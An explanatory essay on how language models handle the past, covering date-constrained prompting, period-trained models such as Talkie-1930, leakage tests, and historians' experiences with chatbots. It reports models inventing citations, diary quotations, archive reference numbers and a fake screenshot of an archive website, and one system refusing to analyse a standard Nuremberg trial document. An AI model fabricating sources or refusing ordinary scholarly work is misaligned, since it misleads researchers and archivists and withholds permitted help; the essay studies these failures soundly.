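*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tested whether prompts can make models answer as if from a past date. The tests covered facts that change over time, words whose meanings have shifted, and 689 questions whose answers depend on later events that the question doesn't mention. The prompts worked fairly well when a question asked directly for later information, but much less well when a later event only influenced the answer. For example, a model told that it is 2019 can easily avoid mentioning the coronavirus pandemic, but it may still advise against investing in a cruise line.

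Economists have studied this problem closely because they often test forecasting methods on past data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average error in recalling the S&P 500's closing level was 0.61% for dates from 1990 to September 2023, but 16.87% for dates after the model's October 2023 cutoff.

When the prompt also supplied the two previous closing levels, GPT-4o's average error was almost the same before the cutoff (0.50%) as after it (0.64%). The direction of each day's change is more informative, because with those levels supplied GPT-4o got it right on 81% of days before the cutoff but only 54% after it. The model had evidently memorised many daily levels. When no levels were supplied, telling it not to use any knowledge from after the previous day raised its average error only from 0.61% to 0.81%.

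In another test, the researchers told GPT-4o to use nothing from after December 2010 and asked for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. An answer counted as right if it and the actual figure were both above 2.5% or both below it. The result depended on where the instruction appeared.

| Location of the instruction | Right, 1990–2010 | Right, 2011–2023 | Refusals, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
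| System prompt only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 1 of 51 |
| User's message only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 32 of 50 |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 38 of 51 |

The instruction had no visible effect when it appeared only in the system prompt. GPT-4o was 98% accurate for the years after 2010, and it can't have been forecasting them, because it was right only 40% of the time for quarters after its real cutoff. The 40% comes from six quarters at most, but the gap is very large. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model refused most of the later questions, whereas a forecaster in 2010 would have given estimates. In FinDendro, an earlier date made GPT-5 label its answers as predictions but didn't make them less accurate.

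### Why good and bad answers are both ambiguous

It is tempting to conclude that the instruction worked whenever accuracy fell. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that nobody can tell. A researcher who asks for a forecast as of 2010 wants

A(weights trained on text up to 2010, question),

where A is the model's answer, but can only observe

A(weights trained on all the text, question + instruction).

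A correct answer may be a good forecast or a memory of the outcome. A wrong answer may be a real forecasting mistake, or the model may have learned the outcome in training and imitated someone who didn't know it. Any observed answer is therefore compatible with any answer the model trained up to 2010 might have given. Economists would call the 2010 model's answer non-identified, meaning that the available data can't determine it, even in unlimited amounts.

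Fine-tuning a model to forget a fact doesn't guarantee that the fact is gone, because the model may only have learned not to output it. A memory test that finds nothing doesn't guarantee this either, since a different prompt might bring the fact out.

The argument applies only when later knowledge could change the answer. A model can safely copy a company's name or reported profit out of a 2007 document, because the right answer is the same whatever happened next. But later knowledge can distort its judgment of the document's tone. A model trained on text about the 2008 crash may classify an article about house prices that seemed optimistic in 2007 as ominous. Even listing the risks mentioned in a 2007 investor call is unsafe, because the model has learned which of them came true.

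Models are good at guessing missing names and dates, so removing them might not make such tasks safe. GPT-4o identified Apple from all 74 of its anonymised calls with investors, and it identified about 31% of small companies from theirs. It did much worse with single headlines, correctly naming the largest companies 7.5% of the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues compare this with 1.4% for a random guess, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%.

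Their conclusion that instructed answers carry "zero information" about the forecast a researcher wants is about what can be proved without further assumptions. In practice, researchers can use the answers to detect that an instruction has failed. When accuracy stays at 98% for 13 years after a pretended cutoff, memory is by far the best explanation. A drop in accuracy, however, has too many possible causes to show that the instruction worked.

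The argument is also less damaging for most historical questions than for forecasts. It concerns what the same model would have said if its training had stopped earlier, which nobody can look up. A historian usually wants to know what people at the time would have said, and some of them left documents. Researchers can compare a model's answer with those documents without determining what is in its weights. The comparison depends on the surviving documents and helps little with opinions that nobody wrote down.

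### Changing the date to expose hindsight

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, devised a way to detect when such an instruction fails without knowing what a model has memorised. One of their prompts tells the model not to use any knowledge from after 15 May 2002, except for statistics given in the prompt. It then gives today's date as 15 May 2005, states that the US Federal Reserve's interest rate is 3.0%, growth is 3.6% and inflation is 3.5%, and asks for the interest rate a year later.

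They ask this many times and record the distribution of forecasts. Then they move today's date far beyond the model's release, leave the statistics and the 2002 limit unchanged, and ask again. If the model used nothing from after May 2002, it would have no specific information about either date, so the two distributions should match.

Models' explanations can be misleading here. For the 2005 prompt, Kimi-K2 Instruct, a Chinese open model, forecast a rate of 5.0% and justified it by the Federal Reserve's habits in the 1990s. The actual rate on 15 May 2006 was 5.0%. A single match could be luck, which is why the test compares whole distributions, but a reader could not have seen from the explanation that hindsight was possible.

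A second test moves the knowledge limit forward to the original forecast date. The model may then use background information about 2005, such as policy debates and speeches, but it has none for the distant date. A mismatch would show that forecasts for past dates benefit from background information that the model won't have when it forecasts the real future.

Every model failed both tests. Because they failed the first, their failure on the second could come from hindsight, background knowledge or both. The first test isn't perfect, since a forecaster might reasonably expect interest rates to behave differently in the distant future. But it needs fewer assumptions than the Federal Reserve researchers' test of whether models mix data from later quarters into their recall. That test assumes that professional forecasts are rational.

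Alam and colleagues found that these biases can change a study's conclusions. ChatGPT's inflation forecasts were about as good as existing benchmarks when prompts simulated past dates, but its real-time forecasts were poor. Hindsight may explain only part of the difference, because ChatGPT also lacked recent news when forecasting in real time.

### Building a model from old text

A period-trained model does not need such instructions because, as Kocur (2026) writes in *Wieszcz-XIX*, "it has no posterior knowledge to suppress". Kocur trained small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. The table compares the largest with four other period-trained models.

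| Model | Intended end of training text | Weights | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, English |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens, English |
| Ranke-4B | several versions, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | 1 billion | 1.3 billion characters, Chinese |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1918 | 0.35 billion | 3.1 billion words, Polish |

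In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) built Talkie-1930 from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They set the cutoff at the end of 1930 because US copyright has expired on works published by then.

All this text came from paper, and computers transcribe old print badly. In one experiment, models trained on standard machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised that figure to about 70%. Newer AI transcription systems make fewer errors, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the old text.

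Developers also have to teach a period-trained model to answer questions, and ordinary chat examples would give it modern facts and a modern style. Levine and colleagues therefore began Talkie's chat training with questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade Talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 as a partner in practice conversations. They acknowledge that this gave Talkie some modern habits, and an earlier version answered in listicles after the grading stage.

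Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, set a stricter rule for TypewriterLM. Every practice answer could contain only words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". A program threw out any answer that broke this rule.

### How later text gets in

A period-trained model has a clean cutoff only if its developers dated every document correctly. Levine and colleagues asked an early version of Talkie who was US president in 1936, and it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws. The final version also produces a few facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, all from after its cutoff. Such facts can come from modern books catalogued with the wrong date, or from introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books.

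Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to dates in the library catalogue. The catalogue gives only the starting year for some journals and other series, so volumes published decades later passed the filter for text up to 1913.

Searching the text for later years isn't reliable either. Kocur found a 1908 loan with repayments running to 1968, and an encyclopedia in which the scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989. But the catalogue's date field flagged none of 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions.

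Chinese text is harder still, because the open collections of old books have no publication dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) first dated each book by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines. Because Liang is both a surname and a dynasty name, this method assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection had little text from after 1644 but included twentieth-century material. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one current in 1840, it correctly supplied the next.

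In a second attempt, Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 date most of the books from their titles, categories and opening characters, then deleted paragraphs containing later reign names, publishers or scholars. A check using different markers still found later material, including 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic. At least four whole books also seemed to date from after 1840.

### Testing a cutoff by surprise

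Researchers can also look for the cutoff in the finished model by measuring how surprising it finds descriptions of dated events. The usual measure is

surprise = −log₂ p(description) / length in bytes,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole description. If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the surprise is 1 bit per byte. At 2⁻¹⁵⁰, it is 1.5.

Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprisal (how improbable the model rates a text) on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues did the same with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprisal began to rise near the training cutoff of each period-trained model they plotted, including Talkie and TypewriterLM, but stayed flat for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern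 model.

These curves show that the models' knowledge declines for later periods, but they don't identify an exact year. Liu tested Lüshi-1840 on a court history that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927 and compared its surprise with that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B. The ratio of Lüshi-1840's surprise to Qwen's was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. The ratio rose gradually, and the increase was already visible in the 1820s. The court chronicles that make up much of the training text for this period end in 1820, so the model had learned little about the next two decades, even though they fell before its intended cutoff.

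Liu confirmed this by training two smaller models on nearly the same text, but adding the later court records and some other books from after 1840 for one of them. The models' measured surprise at events was about equal for every decade through the 1810s, then diverged from the 1820s, where the added records begin. A surprise curve therefore shows which sources about each period a model was trained on. It can't rule out small leaks, and Liu's measurements did not reveal the later material still in the training text.

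Asking about individual events is more direct. Luo and colleagues put 1,744 questions to several period-trained models and found that none could explain more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff. But the models also failed to explain many earlier events, so a model may have read about a later event and be unable to recall it. Talkie could explain 53.3% of the events before its cutoff, and only 34.5% when it also had to give the right year. TypewriterLM managed at most 20.5% and 6.2%. Luo and colleagues also point out that leaked attitudes would be harder to find than leaked events, because no simple question would reveal them.

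### Comparing answers with period documents

A model can stay within its cutoff and still give answers that nobody at the time would have given. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 866 questions drawn from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. The texts include diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. The researchers avoided famous authors, whose works models are more likely to have memorised.

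Each question comes with a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. There are three main groups:

- 359 questions ask for a missing phrase, clause or sentence.
- 273 ask the model to write something that fits the context, such as what a theosophical magazine of 1903 might have said about the soul after death.
- 234 test knowledge and inference. For 62 of these, the right response is to decline. One asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the standpoint of a 1924 radio handbook, but that antenna didn't exist until the 1940s.

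Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways. The first, likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities a model assigns to the authentic answer and to several wrong or anachronistic ones, and treats the most probable as the model's choice. They used it only on open models, whose probabilities are available.

| Model | Missing text | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
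| Talkie-1930, base version | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie-1930, chat version | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

The base version of Talkie came first in every category. Its modern twin, which has the same design and size and differs mainly in being trained on the modern web, got less than half as many of the missing passages right.

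The other method lets the model write an answer freely. For 520 simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the answer with the authentic one, without knowing which is which. The other 346 have many partly acceptable answers, so Claude Sonnet 5 compares each answer with several authentic and false ones. A Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the rating system used in chess, turns the results into a strength θ for each answer:

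chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_B − θ_A)).

If A is stronger by 1, it should win about 73% of the time. Underwood and colleagues then converted the strengths into scores, with the average authentic answer set at 90 out of 100. The last column of the next table shows how many years too modern the writing was, as estimated by a separate program trained to date text.

| Model | Missing text | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference | Years too modern |
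|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 27.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 14.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |

The newest models are far ahead of Talkie here. All four 2026 models in the table scored above 90 on knowledge and inference, but none scored above 71.7 on writing that fits a context. GPT-6 Astra lost only about 4% of the marks on knowledge and inference, so it must have declined most of the questions that nobody at the time could have answered. The prompt helped by telling models to reply "insufficient information" in such cases.

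The scores for writing are approximate. When six people judged pairs of answers, two readers of the same pair agreed 66.7% of the time, and the automatic scores agreed with the readers 68.9% of the time. The researchers estimate that readers reliably prefer one model's writing only when its score is at least 11 points higher. By that measure, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are too close to rank, but all three are clearly better than Talkie. Anthropic's models are missing because Claude assigned the automatic scores.

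### Hindsight and caricature in the writing

One question asks for the view of a US Army engineer writing about coastal forts in 1861 on whether guns with rifled barrels would replace the older smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o answered that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". That phrase implies that rifled guns would eventually win, which the engineer could not have known. The answer scored about 16 points out of 100. Underwood and colleagues suspect that the phrase lowered the score, although the judge recorded no reasons. An instruction to avoid later facts would not have ruled out the phrase, because it contains no fact from after 1861.

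A phrase can be anachronistic even when all its words existed at the time. A medical textbook of 1888 states that "the real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke", while a modern model wrote that the "primary driver" of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation. The phrase "primary driver" was rare before 1960. It also changes the meaning, since "real cause" implies a single cause and "primary driver" leaves room for others.

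Newer models can match the style of a decade closely, but they exaggerate whatever seems most foreign about it. In their nineteenth-century dialogue, characters say "thee" and "thou" where real people of the time would not have, and the women are implausibly pious.

Fine-tuning on period text improves a model's style but can weaken its performance on other tasks. After training on 340 examples from the period, GPT-4.1 wrote prose that was much harder for a detector to distinguish from authentic text. Its score for writing in context rose from 44.0 to 53.8, but its score for missing text fell from 65.6 to 38.9.

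### Why the two measures disagree

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of models. GPT-6 Astra and the other closed models had no likelihood scores, so they could not be compared with Talkie on that measure. But the ranking also changes for models scored both ways. In likelihood scoring, the base version of Talkie scored 44% on knowledge and inference, against 38% for Qwen2.5-72B. In free writing, the better of Talkie's two versions scored 23, against 50 for Qwen2.5-72B.

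For likelihood scoring, Talkie doesn't need to follow instructions, only to assign the authentic text a higher probability than the alternatives, which its training prepared it to do. In free writing it has to follow a complicated request and produce a complete answer, which it does poorly. Modern models struggle with likelihood scoring instead. A long authentic passage contains many phrases that a modern writer wouldn't use, so they give it a low probability even when they could have explained what it means. On missing text and writing in context, some did worse than random guessing.

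Free writing also requires only one suitable answer, and a reasoning model can consider several before it replies. Underwood and colleagues asked models to choose between each of their own low-scoring answers and the authentic text. The reasoning models picked the authentic text 71% to 84% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They can evidently recognise many of their own failures, which gives them a way to improve their answers that Talkie largely lacks.

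### Which approach suits historians

The case for period-trained models is strongest for questions about what people could have foreseen. A modern model's answers to such questions are hard to interpret for the reasons Lopez-Lira and colleagues give, whereas a period-trained model has at most a few leaks of later information.

Another advantage is being able to measure probabilities. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking a passage of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how likely each sentence would have been in other decades, countries and kinds of writing. This could show whether novels accepted some behaviour before conduct books did. A chatbot that writes one convincing answer can't provide this measurement. The researchers add that no model they tested is good enough yet for the experiment.

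In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen suggests combining period-trained models to simulate debates and legal cases. He expects them to become part of a new field of research by sometime in the 2030s. But Underwood and colleagues cite Breen for the warning that training on nineteenth-century text doesn't necessarily give a model a coherent historical standpoint. Talkie's text covers more than a century, and nothing in its training guarantees that it can tell the 1840s from the 1920s.

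However, today's period-trained models recall few facts and follow instructions poorly. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may instead be models that know about the later world and reflect on how the past differed from it. The results in free writing support this suggestion. The best score for writing in context rose from 26.0 for GPT-4o in 2024 to 71.7 for GPT-5.6 in 2026, probably without any developer aiming for it. Modern models also use the context they receive. GPT-5.4's writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when the researchers gave it the wrong contexts.

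Neither kind of model is a sample of past opinion. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people interact with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements. Those who used Talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral. The researchers caution that this doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed, and that the two models differ in more than their cutoffs. Published writing also overrepresents the educated and well-off, which affects both the models and Chronologic.

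For now, a period-trained model is better for studying foresight or changes in language, provided that someone has checked it for leaks on the topic. A frontier model is better for a readable answer in the voice of 1884, but a reader who knows the period should check the answer for hindsight and caricature. The period-trained models that Luo and colleagues list have cutoffs no later than 1963 or no earlier than about 2000, so anyone who wants a 1975 doctor's explanation of an ulcer has to ask a modern model and look for hindsight in the reply.

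## Language models compared with archives

A historian who finds a price in a shop's ledger from 1885 can cite the archive, the ledger's keeper and the page, so others can check it. A language model answering from memory may give the same price, but its weights don't record where the price came from. If a user asks for the source, the model has to recall or invent that too.

An archive also keeps different versions of a fact separate. The first release of a GDP figure and its later revision are separate dated documents, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.5's estimates fell between the first and revised values. Some gaps in an archive are also visible. If the ledger for 1887 is missing, the catalogue skips from 1886 to 1888, but a model asked for an 1887 price may supply one anyway.

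Archives have hidden gaps too. Yakura and colleagues note that an archive's contents depend on what people chose to write down and preserve, so the ledgers of smaller shops may never have reached one. In *The Presence of Absence*, a post for the Royal Historical Society, the University of Leeds historian Waddington (2026) describes a model's training text as an archive with the same problem. People decided what to record and digitise, and the result favours Western and English-language material. Waddington objects that chatbots reproduce these gaps in fluent prose, with no sign of what is missing.

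In June 2025, Waddington asked four leading models to explain effective forest management. All four left out Indigenous practices, which mainstream environmental research covers extensively. When she asked why, each one supplied the missing material, so the models had probably learned it but not selected it for their first answers. A newer model left out the same practices in March 2026.

### Four answers about a 1938 book

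Waddington also asked ChatGPT for the exact publication date of *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938. Germany annexed Austria in March of that year, an international conference on Jewish refugees met at Evian in July, and the Nazis carried out a nationwide pogrom in November. Historians read the book differently depending on where it falls among these events. Over three sessions, she received four answers that needed checking:

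| Session | ChatGPT's answer | What she found |
|---|---|---|
| First | Julius Streicher wrote the book | Streicher published it, but Ernst Hiemer wrote it |
| First | Goebbels mentions the book in his diary | The diary entry is real |
| Second | Goebbels never mentioned the book | False |
| Third | A link to a scholarly resource | A neo-Nazi edition that praises the publisher as a martyr |

The two answers about Goebbels show why repeating a question is only a partial check. She would have known from the contradiction that something was wrong, but she needed the diary itself to find out which answer was right. The link posed a different problem. It worked and led to a copy of the right book on the Internet Archive, so it would have passed a quick check, and she recognised the edition only after opening the file.

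All four answers sounded equally confident, and Waddington caught the errors because she already knew the subject. Her account covers a few sessions, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

In two and a half years of using the same tools, she has also built archival databases in days instead of months, and a chatbot led her to Japanese foreign ministry records she had not known about. She considers the tools a potentially remarkable starting point for verification. Historians lose some time on false leads, but they may also find documents that no other search had turned up.

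Waddington reports the same types of failure across seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and concludes that the failures are not "bugs awaiting a patch". Similar failures in different products suggest a common cause, but they don't show that the failures are permanent. At least one of them, inventing sources, is much more common in some models than in others.

### A diary that isn't online

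*AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) gives an example of what a single document can add. Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, teaches a paragraph from the diary of Setsuko S., a 16-year-old evacuee living in the Japanese countryside in 1944. The paragraph is about the battle for Saipan, a Pacific island where many Japanese civilians killed themselves as US forces took control.

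Setsuko's entry is dated 20 August, more than a month after the battle ended, and begins with a report in that day's newspaper about a story in the *New York Times*. An American journalist had written about the suicides, Japanese newspapers had exaggerated the account, and Setsuko then dramatised it in a school diary that her teacher would read. Her entry is therefore poor evidence of what happened on Saipan but good evidence of how news and propaganda reached a Japanese schoolgirl. To work this out, a reader has to know who wrote the entry, when, and for whom.

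Setsuko's family printed the diary privately in 2019, and Sand's translation is not online. In 2026 Sand asked three chatbots what she had written about Saipan. DeepSeek correctly replied that it knew of no widely known public record of the diary. ChatGPT invented quotations. Gemini Pro wrongly said that Setsuko was a typist on Saipan and quoted an opening line that appears to come from a Japanese soldier's diary. It also described her growing disillusionment, but the real entry ends with a patriotic vow to be as strong as the women who died.

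Sand's explanation is that the question contained little more than a Japanese woman's name, a diary and Saipan. Most English text connecting Japan with Saipan is about the battle, so the chatbots placed her in it and filled in the story from popular accounts. This fits the evidence that models learn frequent material best. An invented diary will usually repeat the familiar story, whereas a newly found one is valuable partly because it may contradict that story. Accuracy scores don't measure this loss.

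Sand also suspects that invention is fundamental to the design of generative AI. The strongest version of that claim is hard to square with his test, in which DeepSeek declined to invent anything, and with other tests that found large differences in how often models decline to answer. He cautions against generalizing from one question.

### How often models invent citations

Invented citations are easier to count than invented diaries, because researchers can search large databases for each title. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models had no search tool. Of the 69,557 citations they produced, 41.7% did not match a real publication.

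| Model | Citations with no match |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% |

GPT-5-mini did far better than the older GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5, so a newer model isn't always more reliable. None of the ten models is among the leading models of December 2026. The rates of invented citations are probably a little too high, because a model with web search rechecked 75 of the citations that Naser had classed as invented and found that 8 were real.

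The models also invented more of their citations when asked for "recent and influential" work (74.1%) than for "seminal and foundational" work (55.0%), and all ten did worse on recent work. Both figures are above the overall rate of 41.7%, which also covers other prompts, so they are useful only for comparison with each other. Classic papers appear in many other documents, while the newest may be missing from the training text.

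These rates don't measure how often a model gives a real work the wrong date. Naser's matching score gives 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and a citation needs 80 points to count as real. A citation with the right title and authors but the wrong year can therefore pass.

Agreement between answers is a useful filter for invented citations. When at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. When one model repeated a citation in at least two of its three attempts, the work was real 88.9% of the time. But models are most likely to agree on famous works, so this filter would discard many real references to obscure ones and would rarely pass a letter held in a single archive.

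Many invented citations have entered the scholarly record. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The share that matched no database record, because of typing errors or missing records, was stable until late 2022. The researchers attribute the later rise to language models. By August 2025, the excess over the earlier share was 0.27% of references in a sample of journal articles from PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of working papers in social science, law and the humanities. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented citations in 2025, assuming the trends up to August continued.

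These percentages are much lower than Naser's because they cover every reference in the papers, including those that people found themselves. Journals caught few of the invented references. In a sample of biology preprints that later became journal articles, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version. A citation in a published article is therefore no longer good evidence that the cited work exists. Even the audit could miss some inventions, because it accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, and an invented title might pass if enough authors had copied it.

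### Requests for records that don't exist

*Important notice*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns people who use the ICRC's archives that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents, and even platforms. It adds that a missing reference doesn't mean the organisation is withholding information. The citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have invented the reference. The warning is important because the archive covers wars and prisoners, so a reader could easily mistake a missing file for a cover-up.

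DeepSeek's reply to Sand shows that the notice goes too far in stating that these systems always produce an answer and can't indicate that no information exists. But the notice is right to direct readers to the ICRC's online catalogue, its archivists, and scholarly works that cite the archives accurately.

The Library of Virginia reports a growing number of emailed questions that seem to come from chatbot users, often citing documents that the library has never held. The library estimates that ChatGPT generates 15% of its emailed reference questions, though only some of these contain invented citations (Vergano, *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*). It plans to ask researchers to check their sources first and to disclose when a reference came from AI. It will probably also limit the time its staff spend checking.

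A unique document is much harder to rule out than a published book. A real book should appear in several library catalogues, but a letter may exist only in one box that nobody has fully described. A librarian at Michigan State University told WCMU (2026), a public radio station, that she can't prove a reference doesn't exist, only report that it isn't where she would expect to find it.

A record invented by a language model can look convincing. In *My ‘methodology’ was a series of errors*, published in Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine, Lyn James describes asking Google's Gemini for the will of Francis Beaton, supposedly from 1652. Gemini gave four UK National Archives reference numbers, all belonging to other men's wills. When she asked for an image of the search result, it produced a fake screenshot of the archive's website with "Archives" misspelled.

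Gemini then wrote that it had invented the numbers and that no such will existed in that series. But by its own account it had no access to the catalogue, so the denial was as unfounded as the original claim. The magazine later asked Gemini for wills of Dorset men named Beaton and received five more references, all wrong. However, Gemini had correctly mentioned Thomas Beaton's will of 1639 to James, who found it in the catalogue.

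In *AI for Archival Research?*, McQuirter (2026), a reference archivist at the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware, finds that chatbots lead researchers to Hagley collections they might otherwise have missed. But chatbots also direct researchers to items that don't exist and to new material that staff haven't yet processed. He asks researchers to confirm every item in Hagley's databases before requesting it.

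### Supplying documents or a search tool

The obvious remedy for unreliable recall is to give the model sources to read. *The leading AI models are now very good historians* (Willison, 2025) describes how the historian Benjamin Breen did this with models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. They could transcribe and translate sixteenth-century Italian handwriting and medical recipes from Mexico in the 1770s. When Breen asked OpenAI's o1 for its most innovative arguments about sources he had supplied, he found the ideas well informed but predictable, like those of a class of graduate students.

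Models can misread a source even when they are given it. When Waddington asked one system to describe an antisemitic German election poster, it called caricatures of Jewish politicians idealised "Aryans". Gemini attributed a passage from *Mein Kampf* to a book by the British military writer Liddell Hart and invented a historical context to match. Another system refused to analyse a standard document from the Nuremberg trials.

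Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning*, tested tools on harder research questions. Their test, HistBench, has 414 questions written by more than 40 contributors, from research assistants to professors. The questions draw on sources in 29 languages, and many require reading a manuscript, picture, map or inscription. The researchers also built HistAgent, in which GPT-4o directs separate programs for searching the web and scholarly literature, reading handwriting, translating, and tracing images. The scores below come from the paper's 2026 version.

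| System | Right on one attempt | Right on at least one of two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 with online search | 15.0% | not given |
| Grok 3 with online search | 17.6% | not given |
| GPT-4o with online search | 18.6% | not given |
| Open Deep Research, a general research agent | 19.6% | 25.1% |
| HistAgent | 28.5% | 36.5% |

Every system in the table could search online, so the scores show how much specialised tools improve on ordinary search but don't show how much search improves on memory. With GPT-4o, the extra tools raised the number of right answers from 77 to 118. Random guessing on the 108 multiple-choice questions would have produced about 27 right answers.

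Closed-book scores would be low by design, because the researchers removed questions that more than two existing models could solve without supporting materials. The last column is also of limited use, because a user who gets two different answers still has to find out which is right. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models, which may search and read images much better.

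A search tool usually returns a few relevant passages, but some questions need a different kind of search. Counting the mills a town had in 1890, for example, may require every record in a catalogue. *HistoRAG* (2026), a question-answering system for 13,601 transcribed pages of local history, comes with 150 test questions that ask for counts or lists. Its developers found the correct answers by querying a database instead of taking them from passages.

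### Searching by date

Search results can match the subject but not the year. Even with a search tool, GPT-5 correctly answered only about half of the questions on superseded medical guidelines. Limiting a search by publication date could help, but the right limit depends on the question.

The best sources for what doctors knew about ulcers in 1975 are textbooks and journals published by 1975. A history of ulcer research from 2005 also describes that year, but with hindsight, so excluding later documents improves the search. The same filter would worsen a search for the 1975 unemployment rate, because the best source may be last month's official release, which includes every revision so far.

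Date-limited search needs questions with a clear date. *HistoRAG* removed test questions whose answers depended on an unstated date, such as "How old is the town hall?" A date limit also depends on correct catalogue dates, and errors in those dates let later text into TypewriterLM. Web pages are also a problem because people edit them. HistAgent can retrieve saved copies of a page from earlier dates, which helps for recent decades but not for years before the web. Nobody seems to have directly measured how much date-limited search improves answers about past years.

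### Transcription errors and undigitised sources

Before a model can search an old document, someone has to turn the page into text. Older transcription software works mainly from the shapes of letters, and many of its errors are obvious, such as "tbe" for "the". Newer systems use a language model to read the image and can replace an unclear phrase with a different one that makes sense. Yakura and colleagues note that Talkie's developers avoided such systems because they sometimes insert modern facts.

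It is unclear how often this happens, and the older software can misread dates too. Even a fluent transcription therefore needs checking against the image, particularly names, numbers and any phrase that seems modern. A transcription also loses evidence that a historian might use, such as a change of handwriting or a crossed-out word.

No search tool can find a document that nobody has scanned or described. A chatbot that searches an archive's digital collection may correctly report that it found nothing about a person, even though the archive's undigitised letters mention them repeatedly. For obscure people and places, "I found no record online" is often the best answer a model can give, and the next step is to ask an archivist.

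### Why 95% accuracy isn't enough for a series

People often ask for a whole table of figures, such as a price for every year from 1950 to 1999. If a model gets each figure right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance that all n figures are right is

pⁿ.

With 95% accuracy and 50 figures, this is 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077, or about 8%. On average, 2.5 of the figures will be wrong.

| Accuracy per figure | All 10 right | All 50 right | Average number wrong out of 50 |
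|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

By the same calculation, if each citation in a reading list has a 95.6% chance of being real, which was the rate when three models agreed, a list of 20 has about a 41% chance of containing no invented citations.

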